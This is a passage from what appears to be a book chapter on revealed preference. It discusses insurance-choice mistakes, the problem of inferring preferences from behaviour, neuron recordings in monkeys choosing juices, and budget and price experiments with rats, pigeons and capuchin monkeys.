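Harrison and Ng found that subjects often made mistakes that reduced their welfare, measured in money, and that the number of purchases was a misleading guide to whether insurance had helped them. In a later experiment, reported in *Welfare consequences of the compound risks of index insurance*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2025) studied insurance that pays out when an index, such as rainfall, crosses a threshold, whether or not the buyer has suffered a loss.

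Index insurance can leave a buyer worse off than no insurance. Suppose someone with $60 pays an $11 premium to cover a possible loss of $39. If the loss happens and the index fails to register it, the buyer ends up with $10, compared with $21 without the policy. To find the chance of this outcome, the buyer has to multiply two probabilities. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 10 and the index is wrong 1 time in 5, the chance of ending up with $10 is 1 in 50.

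The 202 students in the experiment each made 100 lottery choices and 54 insurance choices. They bought insurance in 59% of cases, but according to their estimated preferences they should have bought it in only 50%. By this standard, at least 9 of every 59 purchases, or about 15%, were mistakes. The true share is higher if students also declined policies they should have bought.

About 22% of the students consistently mishandled two-stage risks. For example, they might reject a two-stage lottery but accept a one-stage lottery with the same overall odds. Without help, these students bought insurance in 70% of cases, compared with 57% for the others, and 44% of their choices were correct. A second group saw the same contracts with the probabilities already multiplied. In that group, both kinds of student bought insurance in 59% of cases, and those who mishandled two-stage risks chose correctly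 49% of the time.

Random slips can't explain a score of 44%, because under the error term a person picks the better option more than half the time, however noisy their choices are. Either these students systematically misunderstood the contracts, or they wanted something from insurance that their lottery choices didn't reveal. The effect of the clearer display favours misunderstanding, because the display didn't change the contracts. But 49% is still no better than chance, so misunderstood arithmetic can't be the only cause.

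Harrison and colleagues also list every insurance choice made by one student, whose estimated r was 0.46, close to the value for the square-root curve. Nine of the contracts worked like ordinary insurance because the index always matched the student's own loss.

| Risk | Insurance worth up to | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 chance of losing $35 | $8.12 | Bought at $5, declined at $7, bought at $9 |
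| 1 in 10 chance of losing $35 | $4.13 | Bought at $2.50, declined at $3.50, bought at $4.50 |
| 1 in 10 chance of losing $20 | $2.17 | Declined at $1.50, declined at $2, bought at $2.50 |

Seven of these nine choices count as mistakes. In every row, the student bought cover at one price and refused the same cover at a lower price. No value of r can make both choices correct, so the case for error doesn't depend on the estimate of r, only on the assumption that the student prefers more money to less.

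The scores for the student's other 45 choices look less reliable. The listed value of going uninsured against the first risk falls from $51.88 to $30.87 as the index becomes less accurate, even though the index makes no difference to someone who hasn't bought the policy. The published total of 24 correct choices out of 54 therefore needs checking, and so do the percentages for the whole group if they were calculated the same way.

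### Opposite preferences, identical choices

A more general objection would remain even if every calculation were right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

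The woman with the square-root curve buys insurance at 18 because it gives her a utility of √82, or about 9.06, while the gamble's expected utility is 9. A second person could want to be poor, with a utility of minus the square root of wealth, but always pick the option with the lowest expected utility by mistake. For this person, insurance at 18 has a utility of about −9.06 and the gamble has an expected utility of −9, so the second person buys the insurance too. The two people would make the same choice from every possible set of options.

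More observations wouldn't separate the two explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Favoring the simpler explanation wouldn't help much either, because turning the first into the second takes only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its length.

Some of the shortest explanations are ones that most people would reject. One is that the woman has no preferences and merely follows a rule. Another is that at each moment she wanted to do exactly what she did. This second explanation resembles the version of revealed preference that Harrison and Ng rejected, in which nobody can make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person is longer than these because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For instance, it would have to record how much an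 irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

This is a problem for anyone who uses Dennett's test to identify mistakes, since a short description of behaviour needn't separate what people want from what they get wrong. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argues that the best stance for predicting people may not be the best one for finding out what would satisfy them. On his account, we naturally see others as pursuing sensible goals imperfectly because we evolved to understand them by empathy. The fact that this interpretation comes naturally to us doesn't make it truer than its rivals.

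### What justifies calling a choice a mistake?

Harrison and Ross argue that economists need some account of error, because a typical person's choices are too noisy and inconsistent for all of them to express what the person wants. The student who refused cover at $7 but bought it at $9 is evidence for this. Harrison and colleagues still need the estimate from the lotteries, because the inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice was the mistake.

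Estimating preferences from the lottery choices is reasonable because the two tasks are so similar. As Gao and colleagues note, buying full insurance is itself a choice between a safe lottery and a risky one, and only the presentation differs. But for the same reason, an economist could estimate preferences from the insurance choices and count the lottery choices as mistakes. The lotteries are better for estimation because there are more of them and they are better designed to separate curvature from probability weighting. That doesn't mean people show what they really want when they choose between lotteries but not when they buy insurance. Someone might simply like being insured. Hausman would count that as part of a total ranking, whereas an economist whose model includes only money and probabilities has to count it as an error.

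Harrison and Ross also offer evidence for their choice of model. In an experiment with hundreds of subjects and real money, Harrison and Todd Swarthout found that prospect theory did worse than expected utility or probability weighting without a reference point. Subjects who had $60 and might lose $20 tended to think about the $40 they would have left rather than the loss. This supports measuring utility by final wealth, at least in such experiments. The evidence helps to choose between models that already assume people want more money, but it can't justify that assumption.

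Harrison and Ross's philosophical reply follows from Ross's view that preferences aren't objects inside people. On this view, the estimates are an observer's provisional beliefs, and they think that once someone has applied the method rigorously, nobody could know anything more that is relevant to the choice, apart from its effects on the wider economy. That claim is too strong, because a buyer's report that insurance helps her sleep is relevant even if it changes nothing in the lottery data. And if no inner ranking can decide between two explanations of the same behaviour, the choice between them depends even more on the observer's assumptions.

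Harrison and Ross came closer to admitting this in an earlier paper, *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (2017). There they discuss a proposal to influence investors' choices, which they developed as consultants to an investment bank, and conclude that deciding whether such an intervention is appropriate seems to require ethical judgement about the particular case. Armstrong and Mindermann also think preferences can be inferred. They think people do this by sharing "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

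An economist can reasonably assume that insurance customers don't want to be poor, which rules out the reversed explanation. That assumption doesn't settle smaller disputes, such as whether extra weight on a possible loss is an error or an attitude to risk. In the worked example, buying at 40 is a mistake on all the curves considered, with or without the extra weight, but the verdicts at 18 and 20 depend on the model. When a verdict depends on the model in this way, it would be hard to justify withdrawing a policy from people who choose to buy it. Harrison and colleagues recommend the milder remedy of making insurers tell customers the combined probability of each outcome. Customers who had misunderstood the odds could then change their minds, and those who like being insured could still buy.

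## A monkey choosing between juices: whether brain data bear on preferences

A person's insurance choices and lottery choices can suggest different preferences, and more choices of either kind won't show which preferences are the right ones. Brain recordings might, because they provide evidence beyond the choices themselves. In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published some of the best-known such recordings, from monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. But Gul and Pesendorfer, whose defence of behaviourism restarted the dispute about preferences, hold that no such result could confirm or refute an economic theory.

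### Pricing water in drops of Kool-Aid

*Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2010) describes trials in which a monkey first looked at a point on a screen for a second and a half. Two offers then appeared, one on each side, each showing a type of juice and a number of drops. After another second or two, the monkey received a signal, moved its eyes to the offer it wanted, and got the juice. The experimenters varied the amounts from trial to trial and randomized which juice appeared on which side.

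In one session, a monkey chose between water (juice A) and low-sugar Kool-Aid (juice B). It preferred water when offered one drop of each, but chose Kool-Aid more often as the number of drops of Kool-Aid rose. Padoa-Schioppa fitted an S-shaped curve to these choices. The curve crossed 50% at 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid to one of water, which is the indifference point, where the monkey is equally likely to choose either offer.

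This gives an exchange rate between the juices, whereas the customer's ranking in the café only put the drinks in order. To apply the rate to other quantities, an experimenter has to assume that value is proportional to quantity, so that two drops are worth exactly twice as much as one. The rate also varied between monkeys, juice pairs and sessions, so it describes what a monkey wanted in a given session and may not describe a lasting taste.

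### Three kinds of neuron

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, divide the neurons they found there into three groups. "Offer value" cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, whether or not the monkey took it. "Chosen value" cells tracked the value of whatever the monkey took, and "taste" cells tracked which juice that was. Suppose one drop of A is worth two drops of B. If we measure value in drops of B, the cells would track these quantities:

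| Offers | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for B | Chosen value cell | Taste cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | A | 1 | 2 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | B | 4 | 4 | B |
| 3 drops of A or 1 of B | A | 1 | 6 | A |

These quantities explained the neurons' activity significantly better than many others the experimenters tried, such as the total value of the two offers or the difference between them. The activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

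The experimenters worked out the values from the monkey's choices, so a sceptic could object that matching neurons to those values only repeats what the choices already showed. Padoa-Schioppa partly answers this with data from one chosen-value cell. The cell fired faster with every extra drop the monkey took, and the increase per drop was larger for A than for B. The ratio of the two increases gives an estimate of A's value relative to B that doesn't depend on the indifference point. This estimate was 3.0, plus or minus 1.4, while the monkey's choices gave 3.2.

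With a margin that wide, one cell is weak evidence, so he made the same comparison for 817 chosen value responses. A response is one neuron's activity during one part of the trial, so the same neuron can count more than once. A study he published in 2009 used 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses, which makes the two kinds about equally common.

### A value scale that stretches

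In a later experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used three juices, offered them two at a time, and recorded from 557 neurons. Cells that tracked the value of one juice tracked it the same way whichever juice was the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this menu invariance and suggest that it may explain why the choices of monkeys and people are usually transitive. A monkey that always took the offer with the higher value could take A over B, B over C and C over A only if the value of at least one juice changed with the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex violated transitivity significantly more often than a comparison group when choosing between foods.

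The scale did change with the range of amounts on offer. Padoa-Schioppa's formula is, in effect,

firing rate = c + Δ × V ÷ R

where V is the value of the offer, R is the range of values in the session, c is a baseline and Δ is the cell's span from its lowest rate to its highest. Let c be 5 spikes per second and Δ be 20. An offer worth 2 then produces 15 spikes per second when values run from 0 to 4, and so does an offer worth 5 when values run from 0 to 10. Nobody could read an offer's value from the firing rate without knowing what other offers the monkey had recently seen.

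### What an electric current does to choices

These cells might only follow a choice that some other part of the brain makes. To test this, Padoa-Schioppa's group passed electric current into the area while monkeys looked at the offers, which now appeared one after the other. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, report that in an earlier experiment currents of 25 microamperes or more biased the monkeys' choices, and that the bias depended partly on the range of values.

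They attribute this bias to extra activity in offer value cells. Under the formula, the same extra activity would add more value to a juice with a wider range of values. If the current adds 5 spikes per second to every cell in the example, it adds 1 unit of value to a juice whose values run from 0 to 4, but 2.5 units to a juice whose values run from 0 to 10.

For their 2022 experiment they used only 5 to 15 microamperes. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, they modelled the probability that the monkey chooses juice B as

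Φ(a + b × log(drops of B ÷ drops of A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The monkey is indifferent when the ratio of drops is e^(−a/b), and b measures how consistent its choices are. If a is −2 and b is 2, the monkey is indifferent at 2.7 drops of B to one of A, and it takes six drops of B over one of A 94% of the time. Halving both numbers leaves the indifference point at 2.7 but reduces the 94% to 79%.

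The weak current had an effect of this kind, but only during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two. It made the choices less consistent without substantially moving the indifference point, which corresponds in the insurance experiments to noisier choices with little change in the estimated preferences. The monkeys completed as many trials as usual and took no longer to respond, so they hadn't simply lost interest.

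This is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps produce the choices, though other areas may help too. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) cites conflicting results from experiments that damaged or switched off the area, as well as value signals in several other regions.

Mice have a comparable area. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched it off and found that the relative value of two juices changed erratically. Before it was switched off, the mice had chosen much as monkeys do, and their neurons fell into the same three groups. But the mouse neurons tracked offers by location, whereas the monkey neurons tracked them by type of juice. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026) describes a version of the task in which mice learned what was on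 offer by smell. The odour indicated the juice, and the odour's concentration indicated the amount.

### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

On the standard account, the brain gives each offer a single value and then compares the values. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tested this with two monkeys. The monkeys chose between drinks that differed in how sweet they were and how likely they were to arrive. A separate coloured bar showed each attribute, and its colour determined whether a taller bar meant a better or worse offer.

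A monkey that combines the two bars of each offer should have trouble when those bars follow different rules. If it instead compares sweetness with sweetness, it should have trouble when the two sweetness bars follow different rules. Perkins and Rich looked at trials where one offer was better on both attributes, so choosing the other was clearly a mistake. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two bars for the same attribute followed different rules, but not when the two bars within an offer did.

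The recordings from 322 neurons fit this result. At any moment, about 10% of the neurons tracked both attributes of the offer the monkey chose, and almost none tracked both attributes of the offer it rejected. Between 20% and 30% tracked a single attribute. When a monkey looked at a bar, neurons tracked the value of that attribute relative to the value of the matching attribute in the other offer. In *Compare first, evaluate later*, Hayden (2025) concludes that comparison may come before evaluation, the reverse of the order in the standard account.

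The two orders can lead to the same choices. Suppose one offer scores 2 for sweetness and 5 for probability, while the other scores 4 and 2. Adding each offer's scores first gives totals of 7 and 6, so the first offer wins by 1. Comparing attributes first puts it 2 behind on sweetness and 3 ahead on probability, so it again wins by 1. The car buyer also compared one attribute at a time, but she counted wins and ignored their size, which made her preferences circular. The choices of Perkins and Rich's monkeys fit an additive rule, so the monkeys could compare attributes and still be transitive. Menu-invariant values are therefore only one possible explanation of transitivity.

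Hayden's disagreement with Padoa-Schioppa is narrower than his title suggests. Both groups find signs of a comparison in the orbitofrontal cortex, but they differ over what the monkey compares. In the juice experiments, a single set of coloured squares showed both the type and the amount of juice, so the monkey had less opportunity to look at the attributes separately.

Single values for whole offers also appear elsewhere in the brain. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested a condition of expected utility theory. If a monkey ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst should be as good to it as the middle one. Two macaques' choices satisfied this condition. Neurons in the amygdala, a region deeper in the brain, responded equally to options between which the monkey was indifferent,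 even in a task that involved no choice.

### "Mindless economics" and its opponents

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that evidence of this kind cannot refute economic theories, because those theories make no assumptions about the brain. Dietrich and List find three claims in this position. The first is that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices. The second is that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity. If the second claim is right, "add, then compare" and "compare, then add" are the same theory wherever they lead to the same choices.

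Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had set out an opposing programme in *Neuroeconomics* (2005). In the modest version, economists use brain research to add variables to existing models or to replace convenient assumptions with more realistic ones. In the radical version, they start again from a picture of behaviour in which automatic processes and emotions matter as much as deliberate calculation. An economist who follows this programme would want to know whether someone turned down a bet because she had worked out the odds or because she was frightened, since correcting her arithmetic would help only in the first case.

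Dietrich and List make four criticisms of Gul and Pesendorfer:

1. Scientists' evidence grows as their instruments improve, so economists have no reason to fix theirs in advance.
2. A theory's content can go beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them.
3. Things that nobody can observe directly may still exist, as electrons do.
4. Only research can show whether people maximise anything, so economists can't rule out theories like Simon's by deciding what form a theory should take.

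The point about content is the strongest objection because it applies even to an economist who looks only at choices. Dietrich and List admit that economists could define their subject as one that relies on choices for evidence, which would be ad hoc but coherent. That definition would limit the evidence economists use, but not the content of their theories.

Both sides can use Perkins and Rich's experiment. Their behavioural evidence that monkeys compare attributes came from the animals' mistakes, which are choices, so Gul and Pesendorfer could accept it. But nobody would have thought of mixing up the rules for the bars without a theory of what happens before a choice, and an economist who regards the two orders as one theory has no reason to run the experiment.

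Dietrich and List are just as opposed to replacing beliefs and preferences with brain processes. They accept that the physical facts determine all the others, but deny that the best explanation must therefore be physical. Like Dennett with his chess computer, they argue that attributing beliefs and desires makes prediction easier. If a cat has come into the kitchen because it expects food there, we can predict that it will go to the living room when it smells food there instead. Similarly, anyone who knows that a drop of water is worth 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid to the monkey can predict that it will usually take ten drops of Kool-Aid over two of water, which are worth only 8.2.

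Dietrich and List suggest that Gul and Pesendorfer have a reasonable case for a "brainless" economics but mistake it for a case for a "mindless" one. The case for a brainless economics is a good objection to replacing economic theory with neuroscience, but not to the more modest programme of using brain data to help choose between rival explanations, which Dietrich and List welcome.

### Explaining choices without psychology

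Some defenders of revealed preference, such as the economist Ken Binmore, say that it is a mistake to explain a choice by a preference. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, gives them a better defence by arguing that a disposition to behave in a certain way can itself be a cause. The paper's example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which Vredenburgh calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 stays if at least 40% of her neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves. With eight neighbours, she stays if four are dogs and moves if only three are.

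When the groups are about the same size and everyone has the same threshold, the neighbourhoods stay mixed if that threshold is below 1/3 and become segregated if it is above. Changing the threshold changes the outcome, so Vredenburgh counts the threshold as part of a causal explanation. The explanation is the same whether a dog moves because of fear, dislike or habit.

Vredenburgh thinks such explanations can be better than psychological ones when different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, when the preference can't be separated from the environment that helps produce the behaviour, or when the environment tightly constrains what the agent can do. The two orders of comparing juices are different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, as are the three ways Tony came to refuse pepperoni.

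This argument supports leaving psychology out of some explanations, but it doesn't show that preferences are nothing more than choices. One argument for that stronger view is that economists' evidence is mostly choices, so identifying preferences with choices lets them avoid an inference. Beck replies that this is of little use if the resulting preferences can't explain or predict what economists want them to.

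Thoma claims that ignoring mechanisms also keeps a clear boundary between economics and psychology, avoids dependence on doubtful psychological theories, and lets economics apply to agents who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that functionalism has all three advantages, because it can ignore mechanisms too. He is right, and his reply also works for Guala's dispositions. An economist can have good reasons to ignore the monkey's neurons while accepting that they help make it prefer water.

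### Has anyone found utility in the brain?

Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, notes that the recordings fit the common scale of desirability that economists have sought since Francis Edgeworth in the nineteenth century. Neuroeconomists such as Paul Glimcher think that the brain really computes a kind of utility. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli disagrees and, according to Petracca, argues that this neural utility has made the meaning of "utility" less definite. Economists already used the word both for what choices reveal and for how good an outcome feels, and the brain measure doesn't determine either. Another philosopher, Jack Vromen, has questioned what the title of his 2010 article calls the "surprising finding" that the brain literally computes expected utility.

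The experiments support some of this caution. Offer value cells and chosen value cells track different quantities, and neuroscientists would have to say which of them is utility. The firing rate for the same offer also changes with the range of other offers. Finally, expected utility multiplies the value of a prize by its probability, but the choices of Perkins and Rich's monkeys fitted addition better, so whatever in their brains guides those choices isn't expected utility. Suppose one drink scores 5 for sweetness and 1 for probability, and another scores 3 and 2. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for the first drink and 6 for the second, while adding them gives 6 and 5.

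Petracca criticizes the use of neurons to define what economists study. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad wrote that "economic choice is essentially choice between goods rather than choice between actions", because the activity of the cells they recorded did not depend on eye movements. Petracca objects that people often have to act to choose, as when a diner picks up two bottles of wine and reads the labels. The orbitofrontal cortex also seems to play no part in habitual choices. If a preference had to be a state of that area, Tony would have stopped preferring to avoid pepperoni once refusing it became a habit.

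### Causal basis, occupant or smaller agent

For Guala, these experiments help to fill the brackets in his formula by describing how the offers and the monkey's beliefs about which colour stands for which juice lead to its eye movements. The stimulation experiments matter more to him than the recordings because a causal basis has to help produce the behaviour. The mouse experiments support his claim that similar preferences can have different bases, though a mouse's neurons differ much less from a monkey's than Tony does from a committee.

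A functionalist wants to know what fills the role of preference, whether in a monkey, a mouse or a language model. Chosen value cells are poor candidates, because what they track depends on a choice the monkey has already made. Offer value cells look better, since they respond to the offers and stimulating them seems to change the choice, but they probably combine preference with belief. If the monkey came to think that yellow squares meant water, these cells would presumably respond differently to them, even though the monkey's liking for water hadn't changed.

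Perkins and Rich's recordings are more interesting here, because some neurons track sweetness and others track probability. They might help with a case like Joan's, where bets on the weather could not separate belief from preference. But they wouldn't make the monkey fit the small decision theory the functionalist started with, because that theory multiplies belief by preference. A functionalist would have to change the theory or accept that the monkey only roughly satisfies it.

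Ross distinguishes two kinds of neuroeconomics. In one, researchers scan people's brains and use the results to argue for a more psychological economics, which he thinks is a mistake. In the other, which he calls "neurocellular economics", researchers use the mathematics of economics to model parts of the brain, and may treat a group of neurons as an agent in its own right.

The cells in the orbitofrontal cortex don't seem to qualify, even though each has a limited span of firing rates and spreads it over whatever range of offers the monkey meets. The formula for the firing rate already predicts what they do, so a utility function for the cells would add no more than it did for a single thermostat. The V in that formula is the value of the juice to the monkey, and nothing in the recordings suggests that the cells have an aim of their own. Addiction gives Ross a better case, because he thinks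 an addict's reward system keeps seeking something that the person is trying to give up.

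## Rats with budgets and capuchins with tokens: preferences in animals

The monkeys in the juice experiments had no budget, so choosing a large drink in one trial didn't leave them with less to spend in later ones. Guala and Ross both say that preferences respond to costs, and economists have a detailed theory of how consumers respond to prices. In the 1970s the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio began to test that theory on rats and pigeons.

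### Rats that paid for root beer

In a typical experiment, a rat has two levers that deliver different drinks, and the experimenter limits the total number of presses. The presses are the rat's income, and a drink's price rises when each press delivers less of it. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found that animals bought more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose.

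A price rise makes one good more expensive relative to the other, and it makes the consumer poorer, because the same income buys less. To separate these effects, experimenters adjust the animal's budget so that it is just enough to buy what the animal bought before. Economists call this an income-compensated price change.

In *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015), rats paid for flavoured soya milk by poking their noses into a hole. A rat had 160 pokes to spend, and chocolate and vanilla drinks cost 4 pokes each. Suppose it bought 30 chocolate drinks and 10 vanilla. If chocolate goes up to 5 pokes and vanilla down to 3, the same drinks cost 30 × 5 + 10 × 3 = 180 pokes, so the experimenter raises the budget to 180 to let the rat still buy them.

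The rat should not now buy more chocolate than before. Suppose it bought 33 chocolate drinks and 5 vanilla, which also cost 180 pokes at the new prices. At the old prices, these would have cost 152 pokes, so the rat could have bought them, but it took 30 chocolate and 10 vanilla instead. Choosing 33 and 5 now, when it could still have 30 and 10, would break the weak axiom. Buying less chocolate is consistent with the axiom, since 27 chocolate and 15 vanilla would have cost 168 pokes at the old prices, more than the rat had.

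The rats behaved as the theory requires. Among the six whose data the experimenters used, chocolate made up about 83% of choices at equal prices. When its relative price rose, its share fell to 70% with a compensated budget and 61% without compensation. A 10% rise in the price of chocolate relative to vanilla cut purchases of chocolate by roughly 3% with compensation and 7% without it. The difference between the two budgets appeared before the smaller, uncompensated one ran out, so the rats must have learned from earlier sessions how many pokes they had.

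Wages allow a similar test. Kagel and Battalio (1980), in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, describe four pigeons that worked for access to food. The experimenters halved what each bird earned per response and gave it half its usual food free, so the same work would still bring in the same total, but each response the bird skipped now lost it less food. None of the four worked more than before, again as the theory requires. In another experiment they cite, rats pressed a lever 5 times for 5 licks of water, 10 times for 10 licks or 20 times for 20. The exchange rate was the same in all three cases, and the rats did the same amount of work in each, as long as the lever was close to the water.

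Kagel and Battalio don't argue that rats consciously calculate. They quote Samuelson's remark that a moving particle can follow a path that minimises some quantity without acting on purpose. In their view, observers can learn only in which cases the theory's predictions come true. They add that researchers could distinguish real calculation from behaviour that merely looks like it by finding a prediction on which the two differ, but they knew of no attempt to do so.

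### Where the fit breaks down

The theory usually assumes that consumers return to their old choices when the old prices return. To check this, the experimenters restored the original prices after each change. Consumption usually moved back towards its old level, but often not fully. One rat that chose between root beer and Tom Collins mix drank significantly different amounts of root beer in the two periods with the original prices. Kagel and Battalio suspect that habit caused the difference.

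Sarbaum and Polachek (1999), in *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats*, also found some evidence of this with alcohol. When the old prices returned after a long period of high prices, the rats drank less than they had at first. They responded to price rises but not to a cue that signalled them in advance. These results count against treating a rat's preferences as fixed, though they don't show that it has none.

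The theory fit the rats' choices worst when the goods were food and water, where the stakes were highest. After sharp price changes, hungry and thirsty rats spent less than their budgets allowed and lost enough weight to put their survival at risk. Kagel and Battalio say that nothing in economic theory would have led them to expect this. The result is awkward for the view that choices are a better guide to preferences when the stakes are high.

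With smaller price changes, even essential goods fitted the theory fairly well. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, in *Demand curves for animal consumers*, report that demand fell as price rose, whether or not the animals' budgets were adjusted to compensate. Essential goods were complements, so animals bought less of one when the other became more expensive. Inessential goods were substitutes or had no effect on each other.

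### Capuchins with tokens

Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchin monkeys to exchange small aluminium discs for food. A monkey usually started a session with 12 discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of the testing chamber, each holding out a different offer, and the monkey put a disc in the hand of the one it wanted to trade with. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade.

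In the price experiment, three monkeys first divided their tokens between apple and either grapes or gelatin cubes, at one token per piece. The experimenters then offered two pieces of apple for each token and cut the monkeys' budgets to compensate.

| Monkey | Tokens before → after | Share of tokens spent on apple | Pieces of apple per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 12 → 10 | 47% → 69% | 5.6 → 13.8 |
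| NN | 12 → 10 | 42% → 64% | 5.0 → 12.8 |
| AG | 12 → 9 | 51% → 50% | 6.1 → 9.0 |

All three capuchins bought more apple when it became cheaper. There was very strong statistical evidence that their choices satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which requires consistency across chains of choices as well as between pairs. But a monkey with no preferences could also have passed this test.

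### A random chooser with twelve tokens

The difficulty comes from Becker's 1962 proof that demand can respond to prices even if consumers aren't rational. A chooser that divides 12 tokens at random between two goods costing 1 token each buys an average of 6 of each. If the price of one good halves, it buys an average of 12 of that good, even though it has no preference and ignores prices.

Compensating for the price change doesn't remove the problem. At the new prices, 6 pieces of each good cost 3 + 6 = 9 tokens. On average, a random chooser with 9 tokens spends 4.5 on the cheaper good and gets 9 pieces. AG had 9 tokens after the price change and bought 9.0 pieces of apple, up from 6.1.

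Chen and colleagues were aware of this, so they also tested whether each monkey changed the share of its tokens spent on apple. FL and NN did, unlike a chooser that ignores prices, but AG did not. Perhaps AG liked to spend half its budget on each food whatever the prices, as a consumer with one standard type of utility function would. Or perhaps it wasn't paying attention. Since the experimenters kept swapping sides, a monkey that always traded on the left would also have split its tokens evenly. AG later became unresponsive and took no part in the remaining experiments.

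The nose-poking rats' behaviour is harder to explain as random choice. A rat that tossed a coin for each drink would buy about 20 of each flavour at prices of 4 and 4, and also at prices of 5 and 3, because one of each still costs 8 pokes. A rat with a fixed bias towards chocolate would also keep buying the same share of it. Random choice can therefore imitate demand if the chooser randomises over units of its budget, as a capuchin would with tokens, but not if it randomises over purchases.

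Economists describe a consistency test as powerful if choosers without consistent preferences are likely to fail it. One measure of power is the proportion of random choosers that would fail. Suppose a chooser picks a point on each of AG's two budget lines, with every point equally likely. It contradicts itself only if it buys more than 6 pieces of apple at the old prices and fewer than 6 at the new ones. At the old prices it can buy 0 to 12 pieces, so the chance of more than 6 is 1/2. At the new prices it can buy 0 to 18, so the chance of fewer than 6 is 1/3. Only 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of random choosers therefore fail. If the experimenter averages many sessions before applying the test, as Chen and colleagues did, almost none fail, because their averages settle near 6 pieces at the old prices and 9 at the new ones.

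More comparisons make a test of transitivity more powerful. A customer who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three drinks will look transitive three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. With ten drinks and 45 pairs, she would look transitive about once in ten million attempts.

Even the ten-drink test would not catch someone who always took whichever drink came first in the alphabet. Her choices would be transitive, but they would stay the same if the price of coffee rose tenfold. An observer therefore needs to test whether choices respond to prices as well as whether they are consistent. It also helps to include a choice in which one option is clearly better, since a chooser that ignores what the options contain will often pick the worse one.

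### Gambles with pieces of apple

The capuchins' next experiment included a choice of this kind. Five monkeys chose between two experimenters who sometimes handed over more or less apple than they had shown. In the table, "1 or 2" means each amount was equally likely.

| Experiment | First experimenter | Second experimenter | Trades with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
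| 2 | Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| 3 | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

In experiment 1, the second experimenter gave half a piece more on average than the first and never gave less. Every monkey chose the better offer at least 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

In experiments 2 and 3, both experimenters gave the same amounts on average, yet the monkeys preferred the one who initially showed less. Chen and colleagues concluded that the monkeys judged what they received against what they were first shown, as people do in prospect theory.

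They also argued that losses affected the monkeys more than gains. Let L be the pull of avoiding a certain loss and G the pull of a certain gain. In experiment 2, trading with the first experimenter avoided a 50% chance of a loss and brought a 50% chance of a gain, so the pull was ½L + ½G. In experiment 3, the pull was L. The monkeys favoured the first experimenter more strongly in experiment 3, so L must be greater than ½L + ½G, and therefore greater than G.

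The evidence for this last step is thin. The difference between 71% and 79% was statistically significant for the five monkeys together but not for any one of them. All five also did the experiments in the same order, so by experiment 3 they had had more practice avoiding the experimenter who showed two pieces.

In *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) instead attribute the results to differences in how long the monkeys had to wait for their food, and they support this explanation with three experiments on monkeys and people. It fits experiment 3 best, where the second experimenter had to remove a piece of apple before handing over the rest, while the first could hand over the food at once. It fits experiment 2 less obviously, because there one experimenter sometimes removed a piece and the other sometimes added one. But the argument that losses count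 for more than gains needs both experiments, so it fails if delay explains experiment 3.

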